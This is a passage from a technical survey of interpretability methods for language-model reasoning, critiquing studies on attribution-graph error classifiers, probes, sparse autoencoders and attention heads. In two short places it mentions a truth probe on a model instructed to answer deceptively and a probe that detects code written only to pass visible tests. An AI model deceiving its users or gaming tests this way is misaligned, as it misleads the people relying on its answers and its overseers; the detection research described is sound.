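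The classifier uses gradient boosting, which trains a series of small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the previous ones.

### What the scores mean

The classifier scores every step, with higher scores for steps more likely to be wrong. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong step scores higher than a randomly chosen correct one. Guessing gives 50% and a perfect ranking gives 100%.

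AUPR is the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged steps that are wrong, and recall is the share of wrong steps that the classifier flags. AUPR is roughly the average precision over all levels of recall, and random guessing gives a value equal to the share of wrong steps in the data. FPR@95 is the false-positive rate at 95% recall, which is the share of correct steps that the classifier flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of the wrong ones.

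Suppose two wrong steps score 0.8 and 0.4, and four correct steps score 0.9, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. The wrong step at 0.8 scores higher than three correct steps and the one at 0.4 scores higher than two, so 5 of the 8 pairs of a wrong and a correct step are in the right order and the AUROC is 62.5%. Catching both wrong steps requires a threshold of 0.4, which also flags two of the four correct steps, so FPR@95 is 50%. Going down from the highest score, precision is 1 in 2 at the first wrong step and 2 in 4 at the second, so the AUPR is 50%.

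Zhao and colleagues compared their classifier with probes and with several scores computed from the model's output or hidden states. The best baseline on Boolean steps was the probability of the most likely next token. On the other two tasks it was "energy", which measures the overall size of the logits.

| Task | Graph classifier, AUROC | Linear probe, AUROC | Best baseline, AUROC | Graph classifier, AUPR | Graph classifier, FPR@95 |
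|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean | 75.87 | 52.91 | 58.81 | 0.97 | 79.17 |
| Arithmetic | 92.47 | 54.22 | 76.45 | 28.92 | 37.09 |
| GSM8K | 70.17 | 55.86 | 62.55 | 14.3 | 79.61 |

The Boolean AUROC of 76 has a standard error of about 4 points, because the test set contains a fifth of the steps and so only about 50 wrong ones. The lead over the baselines is still probably real.

### False alarms when errors are rare

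If 0.2% of steps are wrong, 100,000 Boolean steps contain 200 wrong ones and 99,800 correct ones. A threshold that catches 95% of the wrong steps flags 190 of them, along with 79.17% of the correct steps, or about 79,000. Only about one flagged step in 420 is wrong, which is hardly better than checking steps at random, since one step in 500 is wrong overall. AUROC doesn't reflect this because it compares wrong steps with correct ones regardless of how rare wrong steps are.

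Llama's true error rate is probably higher than 0.2%, because the labelling removed so many mistakes. If 3% of steps were wrong and the classifier did equally well on the removed mistakes, one alarm in 28 would be real. On arithmetic, one alarm in 33 is real at the measured error rate. A stricter threshold catches fewer errors but makes the arithmetic alarms much more reliable, as the AUPR of 28.92 indicates. Replacing gradient boosting with a random forest, which averages many separately trained trees, raised the arithmetic AUPR to 43.68.

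Zhao and colleagues present the method as a research tool rather than a practical checker, since it takes orders of magnitude more computation than the alternatives. Its value therefore depends on what we can learn about circuits by comparing it with the probe.

### Why the graph statistics beat the probe

The classifier had several advantages over the probe that were unrelated to circuits. One was that it could combine its inputs nonlinearly, but this did not matter much. Logistic regression, a linear method, scored 76.4 on Boolean steps, 89.5 on arithmetic and 73.8 on GSM8K when given the same graph statistics. A nonlinear probe on the model's activations scored only 53.63, 54.41 and 56.02.

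The classifier also receives the output's top probability and entropy, which might indicate uncertainty in the model's output. Removing all the global statistics, including these two, lowered the AUROC on arithmetic from 92.47 to 89.62, still far above the best baseline. Output uncertainty therefore isn't the main explanation either.

A more serious problem is the probe's input, which is the average of the activations over all the tokens in a step. If only one token in twenty carries the relevant information, averaging shrinks that signal to a twentieth and mixes it with variation from the other nineteen. The researchers also tried a probe on the last token, which did slightly worse, but they don't report a probe on the "=" token before a result.

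For Boolean steps and GSM8K, the best probe on validation data used layer 0, the token embeddings. An average of token embeddings depends on which words a step contains but not on their order. "False or True = True" is correct and "True or True = False" is wrong, but they contain the same words, so this probe can't distinguish them except through small differences in how the tokeniser treats spaces. Later layers must contain more information about correctness. The validation data had so few wrong steps that it probably couldn't identify the best layer.

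The probe also reads only one layer, while the graph statistics summarise all 32. A fairer baseline would train a probe on activations from every layer at a well-chosen token. Another would train the classifier on transcoder activations without computing links between features. Zhao and colleagues report neither, so their result doesn't show that the links matter.

The paper's ablation suggests that the links contribute little. Removing the topological statistics reduced the AUROC on arithmetic by only 1.58 points, to 90.89, while removing the node statistics reduced it by 4.16 points. The smaller drop may understate how informative topology is, because the groups of statistics overlap. For example, density depends partly on the number of nodes, which the classifier still receives from the global statistics. Training on the topological statistics alone would show how informative they are.

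Graphs computed at the end of the previous step, before the model had written any of the current one, still gave an AUROC of 85.95 on arithmetic, and on GSM8K they did as well as the later graphs (70.32 against 70.17). Much of the signal therefore exists before the mistake. It could be an early sign of a bad plan, since some mistakes begin with the choice of operation. It could also reflect how complicated the remaining expression is, or what kind of step comes next. The classifier still beat the baselines when the researchers tested expressions with 5, 7 and 10 operators separately, so the number of operators can't explain all of its advantage.

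The researchers also plotted the statistics in two dimensions and found that wrong steps form a dense cluster inside the wider spread of correct ones. They interpret the area without wrong steps as a "zone of computational integrity". But GSM8K has about 14 correct steps for every wrong one, so the outer parts of such a plot would contain mostly correct steps even if the two groups had the same distribution.

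### Transfer between tasks

If the statistics measured some general breakdown in reasoning, a classifier trained on one task should work on the others. Zhao and colleagues found that it mostly didn't:

| Trained on | AUROC on Boolean | AUROC on arithmetic | AUROC on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean | 75.87 | 69.59 | 44.37 |
| Arithmetic | 61.58 | 92.47 | 57.04 |
| GSM8K | 45.77 | 55.11 | 70.17 |
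| All three | 65.18 | 90.51 | 70.62 |
| Best baseline, for comparison | 58.81 | 76.45 | 62.55 |

The Boolean and arithmetic classifiers retain some of their accuracy on each other's task, and the arithmetic one slightly beats the Boolean baseline. The two tasks also have similar solution formats. Scores fall below 50 when the Boolean classifier is tested on GSM8K and when the GSM8K classifier is tested on Boolean steps, so the patterns that indicate an error in one are slightly more common among correct steps in the other. The arithmetic classifier also does poorly on GSM8K, although word problems involve a lot of arithmetic.

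The researchers conclude that different kinds of reasoning fail in different ways. This is plausible, but a classifier that had learned incidental properties of each task's text would also fail to transfer. A classifier trained on all three tasks does well on arithmetic and GSM8K, which shows that one classifier can learn several sets of patterns. However, its Boolean score is more than 10 points lower than the specialised classifier's.

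*Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (2026) applies similar statistics to questions that a model answers using retrieved documents. Across the study's datasets, correct answers tended to have deeper and denser graphs than wrong answers, with influence spread over many nodes instead of concentrated in a few. This pattern is more specific than a classifier's score, but it is still a correlation between graph shape and correctness.

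### Zeroing a multiplication feature

The strongest reason to build an attribution graph is that it identifies particular features, which a researcher can then change. Zhao and colleagues tried this on the expression (7\*((5+9)+7)). Llama correctly computed 5 + 9 = 14, but then multiplied 14 by 7 instead of adding 7. It got 98 and ended with 105 instead of 147.

The classifier flagged the multiplication step, and its most important statistics indicated an unusually high activation in a late layer. The researchers traced this to one feature in the last layer, which they associate with multiplication. When they reran the model up to the mistake and set this feature to zero, Llama computed 14 + 7 = 21 and reached the correct answer.

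In another example, (-(5+(4\*9))), Llama reached 41 and then subtracted it from −1, giving −42. When the researchers increased the activation of a multiplication feature, Llama multiplied 41 by −1 and gave the correct answer, −41.

These experiments show that changing one feature can change which step Llama writes, which a probe's accuracy can't show. But the feature may have little to do with understanding the order of operations. It is in the last layer, so no later layer can process its output, and it affects the answer only by directly raising or lowering logits. It may simply promote the word "Multiply", which began the wrong step. Suppressing it would then make that word less likely and leave addition, which was the only other operation in the expression and happened to be correct. One could test this by lowering the logit of "Multiply" directly and seeing whether Llama makes the same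 correction. Llama also multiplied 7 by 21 in its next step, so either the researchers had stopped suppressing the feature by then or the model can multiply without it.

An example from another model shows how such a feature could mislead. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) presents an attribution graph for a model that proposes the answer 70 and then writes "Wait", as if it had found a problem. The main causes of "Wait" were features that promote such words and features that respond to prompt formatting. The graph contained no features that checked the answer or expressed uncertainty, and the proposed answer did not contribute meaningfully to "Wait".

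The paper describes two successful repairs but gives no success rate, so we can't tell how often the method works. A method that worked one time in ten would produce about two successes in twenty attempts. A more convincing experiment would set the procedure in advance, apply it to every flagged step in a test set, and count how many steps it repairs and how many correct steps it spoils. It would also suppress other features that are equally active on the same prompts, to check whether the choice of feature matters.

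### Probes that read a better position

A probe can detect arithmetic errors well if it reads the right token. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) gave Gemma 2 2B three-digit sums and read its residual stream at the "=" just before the answer. They looked only at the first digit of the result, where most of the model's errors occurred.

The type of probe mattered a good deal. A linear regressor that predicted the digit as a number failed at every layer, probably because the model arranges digits roughly in a circle and not along a line. A linear classifier with separate weights for each digit reached about 92% in the last few layers. So did a circular probe, which projects the activation onto a plane and reads the digit from the angle:

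$$\theta = \mathrm{atan2}(w_1 \cdot h,\; w_2 \cdot h), \qquad \text{digit} = \frac{10\,\theta}{2\pi}$$

One set of probes predicted the first digit the model was about to write. Another set, trained on the true sums, recovered the correct first digit with over 90% accuracy, even though the model's own answer was wrong on half of the sums. Comparing the two predictions gives an error detector. For 327+471, if the first probe outputs 8 and the second outputs 7, the detector predicts an error. Most of these detectors exceeded 90% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

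A probe might succeed by doing the addition itself. To check this, Sun and colleagues trained nonlinear probes at layer 5 and recovered the digits of both operands with 88% to 100% accuracy. But probes for the sum did well only in much later layers, so access to the operands wasn't enough for a probe to compute the sum. The researchers think the late activations contain partial, noisy information about the correct result, which the probes refine, but this doesn't show that the model uses that information.

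The detectors trained on plain sums kept over 80% accuracy on addition steps within chains of thought. When the researchers prompted the model again at the flagged steps, it corrected up to 11% of its wrong steps and made none of the correct ones wrong.

These results aren't directly comparable with those of Zhao and colleagues. A detector that handles one digit of an addition couldn't detect that Llama had dropped a bracket or used the wrong operation. The balanced data also make the detector look more useful than it would be when errors are rare. If it were right on 90% of both correct and wrong steps, then at an error rate of 1.2% it would raise about nine false alarms for every error it caught. But the results show that probes can do better than the score near 50 from one averaged-state probe.

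### Predicting success before the model writes anything

Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, asked instead whether a linear probe can predict success on a whole problem before the model begins its answer. They read activations at the tokens that mark the end of the user's question and chose the layer and token using validation data.

A probe on the activations of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, predicted whether the most common of five sampled answers was correct. Its AUROC was 84.5 on MATH, a set of competition problems, and 78.4 on GSM8K. The model fails on only 5.5% of the GSM8K problems, so a probe can work even when errors are rare. On MATH, part of the signal comes from the wording of the question, since a classifier that used only word frequencies scored 76.1. The same classifier scored 56.8 on GSM8K, so the activations added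 much more there.

The probes for this model also transferred fairly well. A probe trained on MATH scored 72.0 on GSM8K, and one trained on GSM8K scored 79.4 on MATH. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which writes long chains of thought, the corresponding scores were only 51.5 and 58.9.

Lugoloobi and colleagues report that probes get worse when a model reasons for longer. With GPT-OSS-20B, the average AUROC fell from 78 at the lowest reasoning setting to 64 at the highest. Much of this fall comes from AIME, a harder competition with only 30 test problems. At the highest setting the model solved 93% of them, leaving about two failures to predict, so the AIME part of the average is mostly noise. The AUROC did not decline on MATH (84.8 and 85.5), but it fell from 79.3 to 69.1 on a much larger set of 2,975 competition problems, so the effect seems real for some problems.

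A probe of this kind estimates how hard the problem is for the model. It can't identify which step will fail, because the model hasn't written any steps yet. The researchers used such probes to send each problem to one of several models, and matched the most expensive model's accuracy on MATH at about 70% lower cost. This also suggests that step-level methods may get their scores partly by detecting that a problem is hard.

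### Sparse features for whole steps

An ordinary SAE describes the activation at one token, but a reasoning step contains many tokens. In *Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) therefore trained an autoencoder that represents a whole step with one feature vector. Its encoder and decoder are language models initialised from Qwen2.5-0.5B or Llama 3.2 1B. The encoder reads the problem, the earlier steps and the current step. The decoder is trained to reconstruct the current step's text from the features, the problem and the earlier steps. Because the decoder already has the context, the features need to encode only what is new in the step, and a sparsity penalty discourages them from encoding more.

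Yang and colleagues trained classifiers to predict from these features whether a step is correct. The baseline in the table always gives the more common label:

| Input to the classifier | Accuracy on GSM8K | Accuracy on MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 70.49% | 70.65% |
| Token-level SAE features, combined over the step | 74.38% | 86.88% |
| Step-level features, Qwen | 78.58% | 82.74% |
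| Step-level features, Llama | 80.55% | 86.24% |
| Encoder output before the sparse layer, Llama | 73.42% | 79.11% |

Step-level features performed best on GSM8K, but combined token-level features performed best by a small margin on MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH. The sparse features also outperformed the encoder output they are computed from. Since they can't contain more information than that output, the sparse layer must make the information easier for the classifier to use.

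The classifier is a three-layer neural network, although the paper describes this as linear probing. The features also aren't very sparse. On average, 29% of them are active for a step in the Qwen version and 16% in the Llama version, compared with at most 0.1% in the transcoders of Zhao and colleagues.

Yang and colleagues infer that language models are partly aware of whether a step is correct before they write it, but their experiment can't show this because the encoder reads the finished step. The encoder is closer to a trained checker of the model's text than to a probe of the computation that produced it, and it doesn't provide a circuit. Using its correctness predictions to weight votes among 16 sampled answers raised GSM8K accuracy over ordinary majority voting from 46.2% to 46.8% for Qwen2.5-0.5B, and from 16.6% to 19.4% for Llama 3.2 1B.

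## What a probe for reasoning detects, and the circuit behind it

The probes in the previous section predicted whether a model would get a problem or a step right. Other researchers have trained probes to recognise which kind of reasoning a task requires. A probe can score perfectly on this task without detecting reasoning at all, so high accuracy does not show that the model reasons differently about each kind, although some researchers take it as a sign of this.

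### Three kinds of reasoning, or three datasets

In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-14B, a 40-layer model, 250 questions from each of three benchmarks. LogiQA 2.0 tests deduction, ARC-Challenge consists of science questions, which the researchers treat as inductive, and αNLI tests abduction by asking which of two hypotheses better explains a pair of observations. At each layer, they trained a linear probe to identify the kind of reasoning from the activations at the last token of the prompt. The probe at layer 32 had a cross-validated accuracy of 100%.

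The questions for each of the three kinds of reasoning came from a single benchmark. All the deductive questions, for example, came from LogiQA. A probe could therefore classify every question correctly just by recognising its benchmark. The benchmarks differ in subject matter and wording, and αNLI has two answer options while the others have four. The number of options wasn't the only clue, because accuracy stayed almost perfect when the researchers used only the two benchmarks with four options.

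To remove such differences, they fitted a regression that predicted each activation vector from the benchmark, the number of options and the length of the model's response. They subtracted the prediction and trained a new probe on what was left. Its accuracy was about 33.5%, compared with 33.3% for guessing.

Sahoo and colleagues conclude that format explains the whole separation. This experiment can't show that, because the regression removed the kind of reasoning along with the benchmark. Leaving aside the other two variables and the regression's regularisation, the prediction for a question from benchmark $c$ is just the average activation $\mu_c$ for that benchmark, so the probe receives

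$$r = h - \mu_c$$

The average of $r$ is zero for all three benchmarks. The classes therefore have the same average along every direction, and logistic regression can do no better than ignore its input. This would happen even if Qwen3 had a direction for deduction. Sahoo and colleagues partly concede this, and suggest removing only the number of options and the response length in future work. In their data, the kind of reasoning can't be separated from the source of the question. This makes the 100% result uninformative, but it doesn't show that the model reasons the same way on all three benchmarks.

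Their other evidence for a single way of reasoning is thin. When they compared the model's written reasoning with short descriptions of deduction, induction and abduction, the closest description was the intended one in 42.5% of cases. They also tried steering the model by adding a fixed vector to its activations as it wrote. Adding the difference between the average activations for two kinds of reasoning corrected 40.0% of previously wrong answers, compared with 31.7% for random vectors of the same length. Five of the 20 random vectors did at least as well. But this test used at most 15 questions, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect.

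Probe accuracy wouldn't be strong evidence of a learned representation even if the dataset lacked this confound. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, fed pairs of numbers through an untrained network with random weights. Once the network had about 100 hidden units, a linear probe recovered both numbers almost perfectly. To tell this network from a trained one, they reversed the prediction and measured how much of the variation in the activations the two numbers could explain. The numbers explained about 20% in the random network and over 99% in one trained with a strong penalty on large weights. The reverse test is less useful for a single property in a language model, because the activations encode much else. Training the same probe on a randomly initialised copy of the model is a simpler control.

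### Sparse features as a probe's input

A person can inspect the inputs to a probe that reads SAE features, which might make the probe less likely to rely on the wrong property. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested such probes on 113 classification tasks in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, the evaluation mentioned in the Background section. For each task, they picked the 16 or 128 SAE features whose average activation differed most between the two classes and trained a logistic regression on them. They compared this probe with five ordinary methods applied to the model's activations, including logistic regression and a small neural network.

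They then tested whether having SAE probes available would help a researcher. For each task, they chose the method that scored best on validation data, once with SAE probes among the candidates and once without, and compared the two choices on test data. In Gemma 2 9B, an SAE probe scored best on validation data for 14 tasks, but including SAE probes slightly lowered the average test score. They also didn't help on average when training examples were scarce or one class was rare. On eight datasets where the test prompts differed systematically from the training prompts, SAE probes often generalised worse than ordinary ones.

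The features did make some mistakes visible. In a task to detect the phrase "living room" in a sentence, the eight features that best separated the classes included one for living rooms and one for materials used in scientific experiments. Keeping only the most relevant of the eight raised the AUROC on altered prompts by 0.024, and the same step raised it by 0.052 on another task. However, Kantamneni and colleagues found that simple methods without SAEs could also detect spurious correlations.

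### Which of a probe's features affect the answer

SAE features can also help to explain a probe that already works. Let $w$ be the probe's weights, $f_i$ the activation of feature $i$, $d_i$ its direction, and $e$ the SAE's reconstruction error. Apart from a constant, the probe's score is

$$w \cdot h = \sum_i f_i\,(w \cdot d_i) + w \cdot e$$

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, applied this to a probe for truth in Gemma 2 9B Instruct. The model was instructed to answer deceptively while judging factual statements "True" or "False", which is not a formal reasoning task. The probe, at layer 20, separated true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 0.98.

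The researchers ranked the SAE's 16,384 features in two ways. One ranking used the size of $w \cdot d_i$, which measures how closely a feature's direction matches the probe. The other used the gradient of the model's preference for "True" over "False" with respect to the feature's activation. The top 100 features in each ranking had 12 in common, compared with fewer than one expected by chance.

The researchers then removed groups of features and counted how often the model's answer changed. Removing features that ranked highly on both lists changed between 13% and 27% of answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing an equal number of features that ranked highly only for the probe changed 6%, and removing random features changed 1%. The gap between the first two groups narrowed when the researchers chose the features on one half of the data and tested them on the other. Removing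 features from both lists then changed 12.2% of answers, compared with 8.5% for the probe-only features.

The paper's title suggests a probe that reads information the model doesn't use, but the results support a narrower conclusion. Removing the entire probe direction changed 18.1% of answers, so the direction did matter. The trouble lies in ranking features by $w \cdot d_i$ alone, which ignores how active they are. A feature with $w \cdot d_i = 0.9$ contributes nothing to the score if it is inactive on these prompts, while one with $w \cdot d_i = 0.3$ and an activation of 10 contributes 3. When Tiwari and colleagues instead selected the features that best accounted for the probe's actual scores, removing 16 of them had almost the same effect on answers as removing the whole direction:

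| How the 16 removed features were chosen | Answers changed | Relative shift in probe score |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution to the probe's actual score | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| High on both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Alignment with the probe only | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Gradient only | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| At random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

It is less clear what these features represent. In one test on 800 statements, removing the features from both rankings changed 90 answers, 86 of them from "True" to "False", and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. Features that only promote the word "True" would also produce this pattern. Repeating the test with different answer words would help separate the two explanations.

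Before using SAE features to explain a probe, researchers need to check how much of the probe's output comes from the SAE's error term, the part of the activations it fails to reconstruct. Tiwari and colleagues tried the same method on a probe in Qwen3-8B that detects code written to pass only the visible tests. The probe's average margin was 3.84, of which the reconstruction accounted for 1.00 and the error for 2.84. Removing the features most aligned with the probe changed about a third of its predictions on the reconstruction, but almost none on the real activations, where the probe is used.

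### Tracing a graph back from a probe's score

This decomposition covers a single layer, so it doesn't show how the model produced the features. An attribution graph that ended at the probe could. Marks and colleagues traced the circuit feeding a probe in their SHIFT experiment. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) later did something similar with cross-layer transcoders in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, and called the method Concept-Targeted Attribution.

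An ordinary attribution graph explains the logit of an output token. Palit and colleagues keep the same construction but explain the score

$$S_\theta(x_\ell) = \theta \cdot x_\ell$$

where $x_\ell$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and a chosen token position, and $\theta$ is the probe's direction. In the dot products that give the edges into this final node, $\theta$ takes the place of a target feature's encoder vector, and the rest of the calculation stays the same.

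A graph that ends at a probe is useful when a model detects something that its output doesn't mention. If a harassment report quotes an insult and the model continues with "removed", an ordinary graph explains the choice of "removed", whereas a graph that ends at a toxicity probe explains how the model detected the insult.

The researchers studied Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, using probes for toxicity, sentiment, truthfulness and reasoning. Each probe direction is the average last-token activation over about 4,000 positive training examples minus the average over equally many negative ones, with the difference scaled to length 1. The graph uses this direction, but for the reported accuracies the researchers adjusted it to allow for correlations within the activations. The reasoning probe's 87.6% accuracy in Gemma therefore doesn't measure how well the direction in the graph separates the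 two classes.

The residual stream carries information forward, so a property may be easy to read at layer 20 because the model computed it at layer 10. Palit and colleagues therefore choose the layer where the average score of positive examples rises most steeply, provided that the probe's accuracy there is close to its peak. They call this the belief layer. For reasoning, it is layer 15 in Gemma and layer 9 in Llama. For toxicity, it is layer 22 in Gemma and layer 14 in Llama. However, the average score of negative examples may rise at the same layer, so a steep rise in the difference between the two averages would be better evidence that the model is forming the distinction there.

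### Removing features found in only one graph

Palit and colleagues tested whether the model recognises a concept and chooses its next token by separate routes. For each of 50 prompts per concept, they built one graph ending at the probe and another ending at the next token's logit. They then removed the features found only in the first graph, only in the second, or in both.

For the reasoning probe, the average score before any removal was −21.44 in Gemma and 0.60 in Llama:

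| Features removed | Gemma: change in score | Gemma: next token changed | Llama: change in score | Llama: next token changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only in the probe's graph | +5.05 | 0% | −0.21 | 0% |
| Only in the logit's graph | +0.53 | 92% | −0.03 | 100% |
| In both graphs | +10.20 | 17% | −0.93 | 58% |

The researchers conclude that "knowing and saying" use separate circuits, but much of the table follows from how they chose the features. A feature enters the probe's graph because it influences the score, so removing it should change the score. The informative result is that the next token never changed, although this is less surprising given that the first group excludes every feature that the other graph kept as important for the next token. The second group's small effect on the score may also be partly due to the experiment's design, since removing a feature after layer 15 can't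 alter a score read at layer 15.

In Gemma, the reasoning probe depends heavily on features that also help to choose the next token, which is evidence against a clean separation between the two graphs. These shared features made up about 195 of the roughly 325 features in the probe's graph, and removing them moved the score twice as far as removing the others.

Another problem with the Gemma result is that the reasoning score was negative on every test prompt, so the graph mostly describes why the probe did not detect reasoning. Removing features brought the score closer to zero, which Palit and colleagues count as the expected effect with its sign reversed. The Llama result is more straightforward because the score was positive and removing features reduced it by about a third.

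The next token is also a poor measure of whether a model uses information about reasoning. After a question, it may be a line break or the first word of a standard opening, which would be the same whether or not the model had recognised that the question takes two steps. Measuring whether the final answer is still correct would be more informative. The experiment also needs a control that removes the same number of active features, chosen at random. Without one, we can't tell whether the 92% is due to the particular features in the logit's graph or just to removing about 540 features at once.

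The toxicity probe gave a larger effect. In Gemma, removing the features found only in the probe's graph lowered the average score from 102.52 to 41.28 without changing any next tokens. Removing those found only in the logit's graph changed every next token and moved the score by less than 1. Removing the features in both graphs again had a slightly larger effect on the score, lowering it by 66.02, and changed 38% of next tokens. In Llama, removing the features found only in the probe's graph lowered the score from 0.43 to −0.10, but removing the shared ones raised it to 0.67. These results are better evidence that a model can register a concept without immediately expressing it, but they aren't evidence about reasoning.

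### Confounds that a graph can expose

The reasoning probe has the same weakness as the one for Qwen3, because the dataset a question comes from determines its label. The positive examples come from HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, such as "The director of Spirited Away also directed which earlier film featuring a young witch?" The negative examples come from TriviaQA and need only one fact, as in "In which year was the Eiffel Tower completed?" The weakness remains even if, as Palit and colleagues argue, using general-knowledge questions in both sets controls for question structure.

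The paper's own graphs suggest that the structure of a prompt matters. One feature appeared in the graphs for 71 reasoning prompts but in none of those for single-fact prompts. The texts that activate it compare two alternatives, such as "formal or casual". A question can offer two alternatives without requiring several steps of reasoning, as in "Is the Eiffel Tower in Paris or Rome?" The feature's exact identity is uncertain, because the main text places it in layer 11 and the appendix in layer 0.

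The probe's accuracy did not reveal this. However, the graph doesn't prove that the probe depends on the form of the question, because a feature can appear in many graphs and contribute little to each. The researchers could explain at most 14% of the variance in the reasoning score from which features were present. A direct test would use one-step and multi-step questions, each with and without a comparison. If the probe's score changed with the comparison but not with the number of steps, that would confirm that the probe depends on the form of the question.

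The two features that best predicted the toxicity score come from the first layer. One responds to insults about a person's intelligence, and the other to expletives and slurs. Palit and colleagues argue that the toxicity dataset isolates the intent to harm because it pairs each toxic sentence with a polite version on the same topic, but a probe that relied on these two features might miss a politely worded threat.

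A researcher could have found either problem more easily by training a classifier on the words in each dataset, which would show what shortcuts the data allow. The graph also suggests which shortcuts this probe may be relying on, and it identifies features that the researcher can remove to check.

Palit and colleagues also claim that the shape of a graph predicts how accurate a probe will be. They used 35 statistics similar to those of Zhao and colleagues to predict accuracy at each layer, and in Gemma the predictions had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the true values. This test was easy because the predictor could train on layers 14 and 16 before being tested on layer 15, and the graphs at neighbouring layers were nearly identical from the middle layers onwards. A harder test, holding out a whole concept, still gave correlations of 0.93 to 0.95 for sentiment and reasoning in Gemma, but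 in Llama the correlations ranged from −0.74 to 0.48.

### Does a "reasoning feature" deserve its name?

A graph can help explain a probe only if the graph's features are labelled accurately, and those labels can be confounded in the same ways as the probe. Researchers often find "reasoning features" by comparing SAE activations on chains of thought with activations on other text. Chains of thought contain many words like "wait" and "let", so a feature that detects one of these words would be labelled a reasoning feature too.

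Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, give a mathematical reason to expect such features. In their simplified model, an activation contains a stable cue of size $a$ in one direction and a varying part of typical total size $b$, spread evenly over $n$ other directions:

$$h = a\,v_1 + b\,g, \qquad g_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0, 1/n)$$

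With an L1 penalty of strength $\lambda$, the best sparse code shrinks every component by $\lambda/2$ and sets any component smaller than that to zero. For $a = b = 1$, $n = 100$ and $\lambda = 0.4$, the component for the cue word "wait" shrinks from 1 to 0.8. The other components, which carry the varied content of the reasoning, have a typical size of only 0.1, so most of them become zero and the code retains about 1% of their total squared size.

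The calculation assumes that reasoning has no stable direction of its own. If it had one, the sparse code would keep that direction as easily as the cue, so experiments have to test the assumption. Ma and colleagues require a genuine reasoning feature to be active on reasoning text, inactive on other text that merely contains typical reasoning phrases, and stable when the reasoning is reworded. Their main experiments used the 4 and 12 billion parameter versions of Gemma 3 and a version of Llama 8B trained to reason. They compared feature activations on passages from two collections of chains of thought with activations on ordinary web text, and kept the 100 features with the largest standardised difference for each combination of model, layer and collection.

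The first test inserted a few of each feature's most activating tokens or phrases into web text. Between 45% and 90% of the features became more active, depending on the combination. This range includes weak responses, with average activation rising by as little as 0.2 standard deviations. The range drops to between 23% and 66% if only rises of at least 0.8 standard deviations count. The researchers tried several ways of inserting the tokens and used the largest effect for each feature, which makes a positive result more likely.

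For the features that didn't respond, they used Gemini 3 Pro to look for counterexamples. It wrote text without reasoning that might activate a feature, and reworded reasoning passages to try to deactivate it. Text without reasoning counted as a counterexample if it reached half the feature's highest activation on the original reasoning samples, and a reworded passage counted if activation fell below 5% of that value. Gemini had up to ten rounds for each feature, then judged the feature from the results. None of the 248 features passed. Many responded to phrases such as "Let's break down" or "We are given".

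This is good evidence against labelling any of these features "reasoning". It doesn't show that SAEs fail to capture reasoning, and Ma and colleagues note that the relevant information may be spread over many features. The counterexample test is also very strict, since a thorough search might find exceptions for almost any feature, even a correctly labelled one. Running the same search on features whose function is already known would show how often the test rejects a correct label.

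The researchers also amplified three of the features in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma. None improved its accuracy on AIME or on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. In the worst case, GPQA accuracy fell from 37.9% to 13.6%. The researchers describe the effects as minimal changes or degradations. Since they added twice each feature's maximum activation, the large drops may only show that a strong enough disturbance damages the model.

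The label "reasoning" is unusually hard to test because nobody can list all the texts it should apply to. The addition features in Claude 3.5 Haiku have much narrower labels, which Ameisen and colleagues could check against every two-digit sum. In a logic task, a researcher could similarly check the feature label "the prompt asserted A" by varying the letters, premise order and wording while tracking whether A was asserted. A probe for the same property should have to pass the same checks.

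## Propositional logic and syllogisms: the part played by attention

A feature for "the prompt asserted A" would supply only one of the facts that a longer deduction needs. For example, a prompt might contain the premises "K or L implies M. R implies S. K is true. L is false. R is true." and the question of whether M is true. The model has to find the rule that concludes M, find that rule's premises (K and L), look up their truth values, and apply "or". Only attention can do the first three steps, because they combine information from different places in the prompt. Either attention or an MLP could apply the "or".

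### Thirteen attention heads in Gemma 2 9B

*A Implies B* (Hong, Dikkala and colleagues, 2024) studied problems of this form in Mistral 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 2 27B. Each prompt included a few solved examples, so the models began their answers with the fact that settles the question, here "K is true". To choose the letter K, a model has to pick the right rule and check the facts before it writes anything. Mistral wrote a correct proof about 70% of the time and Gemma 2 9B about 83%.

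The experiments rely on the three vectors that an attention head computes at each position. The query $q_t$ at the reading position $t$ and the key $k_s$ at an earlier position $s$ determine where the head looks, and the value $v_s$ determines what it copies:

$$\alpha_{t,s} = \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_s/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{r \le t}\exp(q_t \cdot k_r/\sqrt{d})}, \qquad \text{output}_t = \sum_{s \le t} \alpha_{t,s}\,v_s$$

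Here $d$ is the number of entries in a key. To find the relevant heads, the researchers changed only the question. If it asks about S instead of M, the correct first letter changes from K to R. They patched one head's output at a time and measured how far the logits moved towards the other letter. In Gemma 2 9B this picked out 13 heads, which they sorted into four groups:

- Rule-locating heads work at the question's variable. The clearest one puts over 85% of its attention on the M at the end of "K or L implies M".
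- Mover heads carry the result to the final position. The clearest one puts about half its attention on the question's variable, and only its values change with the question, so it always looks in the same place.
- Fact-processing heads read the facts. The clearest one puts about 60% of its attention on the sentence that states the relevant fact.
- Decision heads look at the letter that the model is about to write. When the model is right, the clearest one puts about 80% of its attention there.

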